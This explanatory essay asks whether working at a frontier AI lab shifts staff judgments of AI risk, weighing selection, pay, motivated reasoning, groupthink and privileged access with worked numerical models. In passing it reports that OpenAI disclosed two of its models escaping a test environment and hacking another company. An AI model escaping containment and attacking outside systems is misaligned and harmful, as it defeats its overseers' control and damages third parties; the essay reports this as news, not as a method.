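# Why working at a frontier AI lab might shift judgments of AI risk

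## What is being asked, and five possible explanations

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Some people who work at these companies believe the technology they are building could kill everyone. Others who study the technology at universities, forecasting groups or government offices think the danger is lower or higher, or that the question is a bad one. Some of this disagreement may come from the work itself, because a lab job gives people money, colleagues and information that others do not have. But some of it may exist because people who take these jobs already differed from everyone else. Comparing the two groups today is not enough to separate these explanations.

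### Labs, insiders and outsiders

The definition of a frontier lab is a matter of convention. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and applied the term only to five firms: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Vensure's *California Enacts New Safety and Disclose Requirements for AI Systems*.

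Here, an insider is a current employee of a frontier lab. An outsider is anyone else who judges the same risk, such as an academic, a forecaster or an official. Former employees fit neither group well because they have done the job but may no longer depend on it, so they should be labeled as former employees.

Surveys of "AI researchers" mostly cover people outside the frontier labs. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, of whom 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. Many people inside the labs are not researchers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints LinkedIn staff counts from July 2026 of 5,567 at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind, and many of these people work in sales, recruiting or accounting. An OpenAI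 employee who writes as leogao, commenting on Kovarik's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, thinks most people there have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading, much as at any other company. Claims about what insiders think therefore often describe the views of a vocal part of the research staff.

### Who relies on lab staff, and for what

The public and governments look to lab employees for warnings. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter against the confidentiality agreements that kept them quiet. The Hill quoted their statement that, without effective government oversight, they were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public". SB 53 gives that idea some legal force by barring developers from adopting rules that stop covered employees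 from disclosing what they reasonably believe to be a danger to public health or safety, according to ZwillGen.

The warnings grew much louder in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. A week later, more than 1,000 lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (ABC7, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads the company's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was right. (Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above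 10%.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, argued that it would be reckless to ignore such people because they see models the public does not. They also reported the opposite view, that the companies are hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them, and conceded that nobody outside can check the warnings. A member of Congress who reads this has to decide how much to defer, meaning how far to move their own estimate toward another person's because that person holds it. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, lists reasons for some deference: developers often understand the technology best, may know more about what goes on in the industry, and make many of the decisions that drive it. It adds that the people quoted in collections of quotations are a heavily selected group.

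Staff also provide reassurance about risk, though this gets less attention. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had already reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, lists the survey's weaknesses. On the key question, whether the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning anything under 50%. The form stated that employees' answers would help to rule a higher danger level in or out. Five people first gave an answer more worrying than "unlikely", and the company followed up with only those five.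 METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of trouble.

Outsiders' forecasts can depend on staff testimony in the same way. When Anthropic reported that a later model had made its staff about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that a true fourfold gain would bring powerful AI radically closer, and that it was unclear what the company meant by the number.

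### What "AI risk" covers

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster over a stated period. The period and the wording need stating because people's answers can depend on them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. Someone could think such an incident nearly certain and still put extinction at 1%. Smaller changes of wording may matter less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three versions of its extinction question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, all drew median answers of 5% or 10% in 2023.

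The danger of models that exist today is another separate question. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of its newest models "very low", less than three months before Hubinger gave a figure above 10%. The two judgments are compatible because Hubinger was talking about the next decade and about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which the company had not built.

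People also use "AI risk" for judgments other than the probability of disaster, such as how soon powerful systems will arrive. Much of that depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. The lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This disagreement is about feasibility and timing, and it does not show that the lab researchers were more afraid.

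Judgments of AI risk also depend on how hard alignment is and how far one's own lab can be trusted to handle it. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about how far to trust Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's complaint that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but race anyway because they think no rival would act as responsibly. Hubinger grants that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one, but he believes it is trying its best, and he has stayed there.

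What should be done is a further question, and people who sign the same letter can disagree about it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects comments from signatories of the July letter. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, would like the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

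An explanation for the gap between insiders and outsiders can account for a difference in one of these judgments without affecting another. Seeing an unreleased model do something a year ahead of schedule is a direct reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but not a reason to trust the company that trained it. Owning shares in that company gives people a motive to think well of its management and perhaps to oppose a pause, but plenty of shareholders could still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

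### The five explanations

Selection means that people who join a lab differed from outsiders before they were hired, because of who applies, whom the lab chooses and who accepts. It could make lab staff either more or less worried about AI risk than outsiders. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, whereas leogao reports that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Outsiders select themselves too. A computer scientist who finds talk of superintelligence silly has one more reason to stay at a university, and a charity that works on AI catastrophe will mostly attract people who expect one.

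Pay matters because labs give part of it as company shares (equity), which employees come to own over time, or "vest". An employee with unvested shares gains if the company grows and loses out by leaving early. The sums may be large. Nolan reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Academics have grants and promotions to consider. One lab researcher said that people at universities cannot discuss such scenarios for fear of losing funding, though this is a lab employee's view of academia.

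Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has a reason to want, usually without noticing. That reason can be money, but it can also be pride in the work or the wish to have chosen a decent employer, so this explanation differs from pay. Pay can also keep a worried person in the job without changing their opinion. A professor who has argued for twenty years that the current methods are a dead end also wants a particular conclusion, as does a safety researcher whose standing depends on the danger being real.

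Conformity means adopting or voicing a group's view because the group holds it. In the interviews, one lab researcher described leaders who raise the dangers themselves and encourage staff to think about them. Conforming there could mean worrying more, although the usual suspicion is that labs talk their staff out of worrying. Among academics, conformity may encourage doubt. A PhD student said that raising an intelligence explosion in academia risks making one look like "a bit of a crackpot".

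The last possible explanation is privileged access, meaning knowledge of unreleased models, internal tests and plans that outsiders lack. To the extent that this explains the gap, insiders judge risk differently because they know more, rather than because they are biased. Experience can also add to what people know. Anyone could read about the July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Outsiders have information of their own, including independent tests and knowledge of how earlier technologies turned out. Being close to a technology also doesn't necessarily make people confident about it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people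 nearest a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed from it.

### Adding up the gap

Some more terms turn these explanations into something one can count. Influence is a change in a person's beliefs caused by working at the lab, whether through money, colleagues or information. Attrition is the change in a group's average belief caused by who leaves. A held belief is what a person thinks, and a stated belief is what that person tells a given audience. If the observed gap is the average risk estimate that staff state minus the average among outsiders, then:

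observed gap = selection + influence + attrition + (stated belief − held belief)

This is true whatever the numbers are, because each term is the difference between one average and the next, and the averages in the middle cancel. Suppose that outsiders average 10% throughout and say what they think, and that we follow one group of recruits for two years.

| Group | Average risk estimate | Change, in points | Term |
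|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 10% | | |
| Recruits, before the lab hires them | 16% | +6 | Selection |
| The same people, two years later | 12% | −4 | Influence |
| Those who stay | 10% | −2 | Attrition |
| What those who stay tell others | 10% | 0 | Stated minus held |

Working at the lab has lowered the recruits' original estimate of the risk by a quarter, and the most worried have then left. If one in five left, their estimates averaged 20%. A survey of current staff and outsiders would nonetheless find no difference, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that working at a lab doesn't change people's judgment. A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and attribute a six-point gap to the job, when it could come entirely from recruitment, with nobody changing their mind.

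The table simplifies real cases. News reaches everyone, so if outsiders' estimates also change over the two years, part of the change in the recruits has nothing to do with the job. The influence term combines pay, motivated reasoning, conformity and access, which can move estimates in different directions. A fall of four points might combine a rise of three from what people saw in the lab with a fall of seven from what they wanted to believe. Pay appears in more than one row because it affects who joins, who can bear to leave, and what people think while they work there.

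The zero in the last row is probably the least realistic number. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a saved copy of the July letter's signatory list, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and voice more fear in private, which would make the term negative. If the critics who call the warnings hype are right, the term would be positive.

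## Models of who joins, stays and leaves

Hiring and quitting alone can create a gap, and its size and direction depend on why people join or leave. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have modelled several possibilities, but none of the models was designed for AI labs, so each needs some adapting.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and who could each undertake some initiative alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, V, which is the same whoever acts. Each person's estimate equals V plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative, and each goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

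Suppose V is −1, so the initiative does harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person goes ahead only if their error is larger than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If p is that chance and N the number of people, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that the harmful thing gets done is about 50% with four people and 58% with five, even though each person judges correctly 84% of the time.

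Bostrom and colleagues asked how often the initiative happens, but comparing insiders with outsiders requires the average belief of the people who go ahead. In this example, those people put the initiative's value at about +0.5 on average, which is 1.5 too high, while the average estimate across everybody matches the true value of −1. As a group, the people who act have badly underestimated the danger, although none of them was greedy or biased and no colleague persuaded them.

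The number of people matters mainly for founders and for companies deciding whether to train a more powerful model, because one willing company is enough to go ahead. It matters less for ordinary engineers, because if one turns down a job at a lab, the lab will usually hire another. But the effect on beliefs also applies to engineers, provided that people are more willing to join when they think the work is less dangerous.

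People who know about the curse can correct for it. Experienced auction bidders bid below their own estimate of the prize's value, because winning suggests they have overestimated it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a similar correction for a case in which true values vary around zero. If two people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four are, each should wait for an estimate of 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as applying to all agents. Founders who corrected for it would hold beliefs closer to those of outsiders.

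Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, draws on a concession in the original paper that history does not clearly favour holding mavericks back. That matters for policy, but it doesn't change who is likely to become a maverick.

The same selection effect works in reverse when any one person can block something, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. Whoever uses the veto will tend to have overestimated the harm. So a reviewer who can stop a release, or a campaigner who can hold up a data centre in court, may overestimate the risk for the same reason that a founder underestimates it.

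Bostrom and colleagues also consider settling such questions by a vote among everyone able to act. But they note that this would exclude people who never acquired the skills to act because they decided long ago that the initiative was a bad idea, and that excluding them tilts the vote towards going ahead. Asking only frontier lab staff whether frontier AI is safe would have the same defect.

### Joining because the work is dangerous

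Some people take a job because they think the work is dangerous. The same article includes the historical case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He thought this was a threat to mankind and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, a German bomb seemed likely, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. He thought the bomb was dangerous throughout, but his decisions to join and to leave depended on whether he expected Germany to build one.

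*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), by the economist Canice Prendergast, has a formal model of this kind of choice. Its subject is public servants such as social workers, who care to different degrees about the people they deal with. They also care what happens to those people if somebody else gets the job. In simplified form:

gain from taking the job = pay − effort + (how much you care) × (how well you would do it − how well your replacement would)

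People who care most would work harder than their likely replacement, so the last term gives them a reason to join. People who care least would do the job worse, but that doesn't bother them, and they apply for the pay. People in the middle care enough to dislike doing the job badly but not enough to do it well, so they stay away, which leaves a workforce with one cluster of people who care a lot and another of people who care little.

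This result holds only while pay is low enough that some people don't apply. Above a certain wage everyone applies, and if the employer can't tell applicants apart, the staff become a random sample of the labour force. Below that wage, a raise can bring in more indifferent people than devoted ones.

Applying this to a lab means replacing "how much you care" with "how much danger you see". The match is imperfect because Prendergast's workers differ in what they want, while lab recruits may want the same thing and differ in what they believe. Someone who puts the risk at 18% and expects to do safety work better than the next candidate has a strong reason to accept a job. Someone who puts it at 2% has little reason to refuse a well-paid engineering job. A third person could also put the risk at 18% but stay out because they doubt that one more safety researcher would make any difference. Joining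 to reduce the danger therefore requires believing both that the risk is high and that one's own work would lower it. Some of the people who refuse to work at OpenAI may agree with its safety staff about the size of the risk.

### One population, two kinds of job

Suppose qualified people fall into five equally large groups that put the risk at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18%, an average of 10%. Everyone below 12% is willing to work as a developer, and a small, equal share of each willing group does so. These developers average 6%. A small, equal share of the two most worried groups joins the same company as safety staff, and they average 16%. The average estimates of developers and safety staff therefore differ by ten points, although nobody has changed their mind.

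The sharp cut-off at 12% slightly exaggerates the effect. If people in the five groups, from least to most worried, became developers in the proportions 5:4:3:2:1, the developers would average 7.3%.

The average for the whole lab depends on the mix of jobs. With one safety employee for every nine developers, it is 7%, three points below the population average. It reaches 10% only when safety staff make up 40% of the lab. A survey can easily get the lab's average wrong. If safety staff are more willing to answer questions about extinction and supply half of the replies, the survey average will be 11%, making lab employees look more worried than the population.

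### Founders, managers and shares

Other models concern the fit between a person and an organisation, rather than how individuals weigh the danger. The oldest of these comes from psychology. In a 1987 address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, Benjamin Schneider argued that the people in an organisation make it what it is. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises the cycle he described, in which an organisation attracts people like those already there, selects the applicants who resemble its staff, and loses those who don't fit. Schneider called this attraction-selection-attrition. The model assumes that people can tell whether they fit and will act on it, and it predicts that staff become more alike over time.

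Whether staff converge on a higher or lower estimate of risk depends on where the organisation started, and Schneider gave founders a large role in setting that starting point. Suppose worried founders hire equal numbers of people who put the risk at 10%, 14% and 18%. Their staff average 14%, and the average rises to 16% once the people at 10% leave. If relaxed founders hire equal numbers at 2%, 6% and 10%, their staff average 6%, and the average falls to 4% once the people at 10% leave. The people at 10% leave the first lab because they find their colleagues too anxious, and the second because they find them too complacent.

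The evidence for the cycle is mixed. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, tested the first step on students close to graduating. The students watched taped job interviews for two invented organisations, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded collective effort, and then accepted an offer from one. Of the fourteen psychological needs the researchers measured, only the need for achievement differed between the two groups. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined the last step and found no relationship between similarity of personality and leaving.

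Later and much larger data fit Schneider's model better. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used a representative panel of German workers from 2005 to 2017. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, those who differed most from others in their occupation were more likely to leave it, and those who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike. The last finding reflects influence rather than selection. Since both can make staff alike, resemblance among staff is weak evidence for either one.

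All three studies measured personality, and the German one compared occupations instead of employers. Opinions about extinction may sort people more strongly than agreeableness does, because they bear directly on whether the job is worth doing. They may also hardly sort people at all, if most staff have no firm opinion. Jackson and Chung warn that researchers who measure personality but ignore occupation can mistake the effects of occupation for effects of personality. Likewise, a difference between two labs in average worry may only mean that one employs more salespeople.

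Eric Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010) reaches a similar result without assuming that people enjoy the company of similar people. In this economic model, people openly disagree about the best course of action, and a firm does well if its members choose correctly. Managers prefer employees who share their beliefs because they expect those employees to make the right decisions, and employees prefer firms whose decisions they agree with for the same reason. Firms therefore end up with more agreement than society at large. Van den Steen also attributes this agreement to learning from shared experience, which is a form of influence.

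A manager who is 80% sure that releasing models early makes the world safer will expect an employee who agrees to make the right choice about when to release 80% of the time, and one who disagrees to do so only 20% of the time. If the right choice is worth $1 million to the company, the manager should give up as much as $600,000 to get the employee who agrees. If the employee runs the payroll and never makes release decisions, agreement is worth nothing. Van den Steen's model therefore predicts the most uniform beliefs among people who make important decisions, such as research leads, and much less uniformity in accounting.

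Paying people in shares sorts them by a different belief, how well they expect the company to do. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, asked why companies give ordinary staff options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The practice is puzzling because options are a risky form of pay and a single middle manager hardly affects the share price. One possible answer is that potential employees differ in their optimism about the company. An optimist values the options at more than they cost the company, so the company can hire that person for a lower salary.

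To test this, Oyer and Schaefer fitted their models to pay data from a survey in 2000, to which 247 companies with broad option plans gave detailed replies. A somewhat risk-averse employee who expected the shares to rise by about 25% a year would prefer the actual packages to an all-cash salary that cost the employer the same. The usual explanation, that options make people work harder, failed by a wide margin, but the explanation that options help to keep staff from leaving fitted as well as optimism did. Oyer and Schaefer calculated how optimistic employees would have to be but did not ask any of them what they believed, so the study shows that attracting optimists could explain the grants, not that the staff were optimists.

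Optimism about the company is also a poor guide to a person's risk estimate. Suppose one recruit expects the shares to grow by 25% a year for four years, to 2.4 times their present value, but sees an 18% chance of a disaster that makes them worthless. Their expected value is still about twice their present value. A second recruit, who expects 10% growth and no disaster, values the shares at less than 1.5 times their present value. The first recruit finds the package more attractive despite seeing more risk. Paying in shares therefore mostly attracts people who think AI will be a huge commercial success, many of whom may also think it dangerous.

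The other explanation concerns attrition. Unvested shares discourage employees from leaving when they are more or less worried about AI risk than their colleagues, especially when the industry is booming and the shares are rising. This slows the narrowing that Schneider described.

### Selection among outsiders

Perhaps only people who already feared AI became safety researchers at the labs. Defenders of these researchers can fairly reply that, if so, the forecasters and academics who feared AI may have left to join the labs, leaving the unworried ones behind.

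The five groups show how much this could matter. Suppose all of them begin in academia.

| Group surveyed | Average risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Academics before anyone leaves | 10% |
| Academics after a tenth of the two most worried groups leave | 9.8% |
| Academics after both of those groups leave entirely | 6% |
| Staff of a safety charity that hires equally from those two groups | 16% |
| Lab developers | 6% |

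In the extreme case, developers and academics agree exactly, so a survey comparing them would show no selection effect among developers, even though developers are four points less worried than the population they came from. Safety staff would be ten points more worried than academics but only six points more worried than that population. Comparing developers with the charity instead would make them appear ten points too calm.

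The second row is probably closer to the truth for academia as a whole. Selection determines who is in a small group of recruits, but it changes the large group they came from very little unless many people leave. Universities employ many computer scientists, and they would have to lose a large share of the worried ones before the average level of worry changed much. The reply is stronger for a small panel of forecasters who specialise in AI, where a few departures could matter.

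### Directions by role and by lab

| Model | Developers | Safety staff | Differences between labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | Below outsiders | Above outsiders if they can block a release; otherwise no prediction | Lowest estimates at a lab that goes ahead when others hold back |
| Joining to reduce danger | Below outsiders, if they join mainly for the pay | Above outsiders | Highest estimates where worried people think their presence helps |
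| Schneider | Towards the founders' view | Towards the founders' view | Labs grow further apart as misfits leave |
| Van den Steen | Towards the managers' view | Towards the managers' view | Large, and clearest among senior staff |
| Oyer and Schaefer | Optimistic about the company, unclear on risk | The same | Strongest where shares make up more of the pay |

These predictions conflict most clearly over safety staff. If people join to reduce the danger, safety teams at every lab should be far more worried than the developers there. On Van den Steen's or Schneider's account, the two teams at the same lab should roughly agree, and the large differences should be between labs. An average across all lab employees would not show either pattern.

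## Models of how beliefs change after joining

Someone who joins a lab gains a stake in one conclusion about AI risk, colleagues who hold a view on it, and access to information that outsiders don't have. Psychologists and economists have theories about how each of these changes beliefs. None of the theories simply predicts that working at a lab lowers a person's risk estimate.

### Reaching the conclusion one wants

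Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and accept it only if they find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. But their search for that justification is biased. For example, a student who wants to believe they will do well remembers past successes more readily than failures and builds a case from them. The student feels objective and doesn't notice that the rest of their memory would support the opposite case.

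Wanting a belief to be true may affect only which question a person asks. People who test an idea tend to look for evidence that fits it, even when they don't care about the answer. An engineer who asks "Are we being careful?" may think of a release the company delayed, when asking "Are we being reckless?" might have brought to mind one it rushed.

People can shift their beliefs toward what they want to believe only as far as they can justify. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, but they still opposed it. Vague questions allow larger shifts than precise ones, and people more often rate themselves above average on traits that have no clear definition. People also need enough information to build a justification from. Those who expected to go on a date with someone usually found that person more likable, except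 in a study where they learned little beyond the person's tastes in food and colours.

Motivated reasoning can easily affect estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction, because no track record can settle the question and there are plenty of arguments and partial test results to build a case either way. There is much less room for it in judging whether a model passed a particular test last week.

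High stakes, like those of AI risk, may make people's reasoning more biased. Kunda suspected this because someone who fears being wrong thinks harder and may use the extra effort to justify the answer they want, but no study had properly tested the idea by 1990. Kunda thought the evidence that wishes bias reasoning was strong, but that the evidence for a biased memory search was mostly indirect. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists open questions about the theory.

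### Why a high estimate can survive

A lab employee probably wants to believe "I am right to work here", which doesn't require AI to be safe. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of disaster is 20% if their lab carries on and 15% if it closes. By this estimate, the lab adds five percentage points to the risk, which is uncomfortable to believe about one's employer. Changing any one of several beliefs would remove the discomfort.

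| What the engineer comes to think | Risk with the lab | Risk without it | The lab's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 20% | 15% | +5 points |
| "It isn't that dangerous" | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| "Someone else would build it anyway" | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| "We are the careful ones" | 20% | 25% | −5 points |

Only "It isn't that dangerous" would change a person's answer to a survey of risk estimates. On Kunda's account, the other two beliefs may be easier to reach, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab had closed. An engineer who relies on "We are the careful ones" also has a reason to see rivals as more dangerous, which could raise their risk estimate. Coxon describes this belief in complaining that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but race because they trust no rival. The belief may still be true, because a motive to believe something isn't evidence against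 it.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained a move from a grant-making organisation to the lab, and put the chance that technology built by companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future in double digits. Carlsmith wrote that no private company should be able to impose that risk, and decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being while acknowledging that they could bias judgment. The post shows that someone can hold a high risk estimate and still take a job at a lab, so a high estimate doesn't by itself rule out motivated reasoning, although an unbiased person could also hold all of these views.

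### Learning from colleagues and wanting their approval

Colleagues can change someone's mind without bias playing a part. If people on another team have spent a year testing a model and are worried, it is sensible to move towards their view. Whether this makes someone more or less worried about AI risk depends on what their colleagues found.

People who want their colleagues' approval have a reason to agree with them whether or not those colleagues know anything. This may change what they say without changing what they believe. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) describes an earlier model by Prendergast in which a manager can't measure how hard subordinates have looked for information, so the subordinates slant their reports towards what they expect the manager to have found. They don't come to believe the slanted reports, and the manager would rather have had the truth.

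An Anthropic employee commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* doubted that shares had much influence on their own decisions, but thought their judgment was affected by their social environment, a secure high-status job, fear of hurting people's feelings and the attraction of being in the know. These pressures push people towards whatever view is popular around them, which may be one of concern about AI risk.

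### Groupthink

In groupthink, members really come to believe what the group believes. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in 1972 with a study of policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. According to Bénabou's summary, Janis found eight symptoms of groupthink in the decisions that ended disastrously, though later researchers criticised his account of those episodes.

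Two of the eight symptoms, an illusion of invulnerability and a habit of explaining away warnings, would lower the group's estimate of risk. Belief in the group's own morality and stereotyped views of outsiders could leave the estimate unchanged and instead support the belief that "We are the careful ones". The remaining four are pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to protect the group from unwelcome information. These would protect a consensus that risk is high as well as a consensus that it is low.

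Bénabou asked why one person's self-deception should encourage another's. In his model, people work on a shared project and all receive the same news about it, so they have nothing to learn from each other. But they feel hope or dread while waiting for the outcome, which gives them a reason to put bad news out of mind.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Ten people share a project, and each can keep working on it, at a personal cost of 0.1, or stop. At the end each of them receives:

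payoff = V × (share of the ten who kept working)

V is +2 if the project is sound and −4 if it is dangerous. While waiting, each engineer also feels hope or dread worth 0.2 times the payoff they expect. Then news arrives that the project is dangerous. Anyone who accepts the news stops work. Anyone who denies it keeps working and expects V to be +2 and all ten engineers to keep working. The table gives the total for one engineer.

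| | The engineer accepts the news | The engineer denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine accept it | 0 | −0.10 |
| The other nine deny it | −4.32 | −3.70 |

Denial lowers the engineer's payoff by 0.5 whatever the others do: 0.1 from effort and 0.4 from the damage that their own work adds. If the others have stopped, there is nothing to dread, and denial brings only 0.4 of false hope, less than the 0.5 it takes away. If they carry on, an engineer who accepts the news expects to lose 3.6 and can't prevent it, and dreading that loss lowers their payoff by another 0.72. Denial removes the dread and adds the false hope, a gain of 1.12, which outweighs the 0.5. All ten would still be far better off if everyone accepted the news.

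So one person's denial makes denial more attractive to the others when it leads to actions that harm them, which Bénabou calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. If bad news meant that V was +0.5 instead of −4, colleagues who carried on would be benefiting the engineer, the news would be easier to face, and the comfort of denial would fall from 0.4 to 0.31.

The table assumes that people in denial have no idea that they are. Bénabou mostly considers people who know their own habits and therefore don't fully trust the good news they remember. Such a group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if hope and dread matter to its members enough, but not too much, and if:

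(chance of bad news) × (V if sound − V if dangerous) < (share of payoff that depends on others) × (−V if dangerous)

The left side is how strong the temptation to deny would be if colleagues did no harm, and the right side is the harm their denial does. In this example, if the chance of bad news is 10%, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 3.6, so the same ten people could end up in either state.

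Bénabou expects collective denial mostly in ventures that usually succeed but carry a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. Unvested shares and specialised skills make it hard for lab employees to leave. But quitting a lab, or never joining one, doesn't protect anyone from extinction. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming, which individuals can do little to escape or prevent. The model therefore gives outsiders a reason for denial too, and it predicts that insiders will be calmer than outsiders only if they have more to lose by facing the facts.

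In a company, beliefs spread mostly from the top down. Workers can lose their jobs if their manager ignores bad news, while an over-optimistic worker does the manager little harm. Realism spreads downwards too, so staff are likely to take warnings seriously where leaders do. Van den Steen's model also predicts that staff will agree with their managers, but in that model the reason is that managers hire people who already share their beliefs.

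Protection for dissenters, such as the whistleblower rules in SB 53, should make denial less attractive from the start, because people expect the bad news to come back. Bénabou also mentions a reversed model, in which people who mainly fear disappointment ignore good news together, but considers it less realistic.

### What a private result should do to an estimate

Privileged access works through evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

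P(disaster | result) = P(result | disaster) × P(disaster) ÷ P(result)

Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI is heading for disaster, and a lab secretly tests whether its model deceives its developers. The test has a 60% chance of giving an alarming result if AI is heading for disaster and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of an alarming result is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 24%.

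| Result | Chance of this result | Insiders' estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 24% | 25% |
| Reassuring | 76% | 5.3% |

The average of the two later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%. An outsider who knows about the test but not the result should therefore expect insiders' average estimate to equal the outsider's current one. The outsider can predict that a small fall is more likely than a large rise, but the rise's larger size offsets its lower probability. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule, also known as the law of total expectation.

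Insiders need to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. If ten colleagues are worried because of the same alarming result, that result might justify raising a newcomer's estimate of the risk from 10% to 25%. A newcomer who treated each colleague's worry as independent evidence of the same strength would end up above 99%.

Robin Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a version of the rule for two people, here an outsider and an insider, who each know things the other doesn't. Hanson assumes that they reason by Bayes' rule and share a prior, so they would agree if they had the same information. Under these assumptions, neither can publicly predict whether the other's later estimate will, on average, be higher or lower than their own. In the proof, the outsider's own estimates and the outsider's forecasts of the insider's estimates have the same average across all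 the possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. The averages couldn't match if the forecasts were sometimes higher than the outsider's own estimates and never lower.

The word "publicly" matters because an outsider might know of a flaw in the lab's test and privately expect the insiders to be too calm. Once the outsider tells them about the flaw and they take it into account, the expected difference disappears.

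Real people foresee each other's disagreements all the time, but ideal reasoners cannot, a property that Scott Aaronson's *The Communication Cost of Agreement* calls "completely unlike real life". Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson suggest in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that much ordinary disagreement comes from people starting out believing that they reason better than others.

### What a predictable shift suggests

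Suppose an outsider could predict that the people who join a lab next year will end up, on average, four points less worried than outsiders. Hidden evidence alone shouldn't make that predictable. The recruits may have been less worried before they joined (selection), the job may bias them, or the outsider may not have accounted for what the lab was likely to find.

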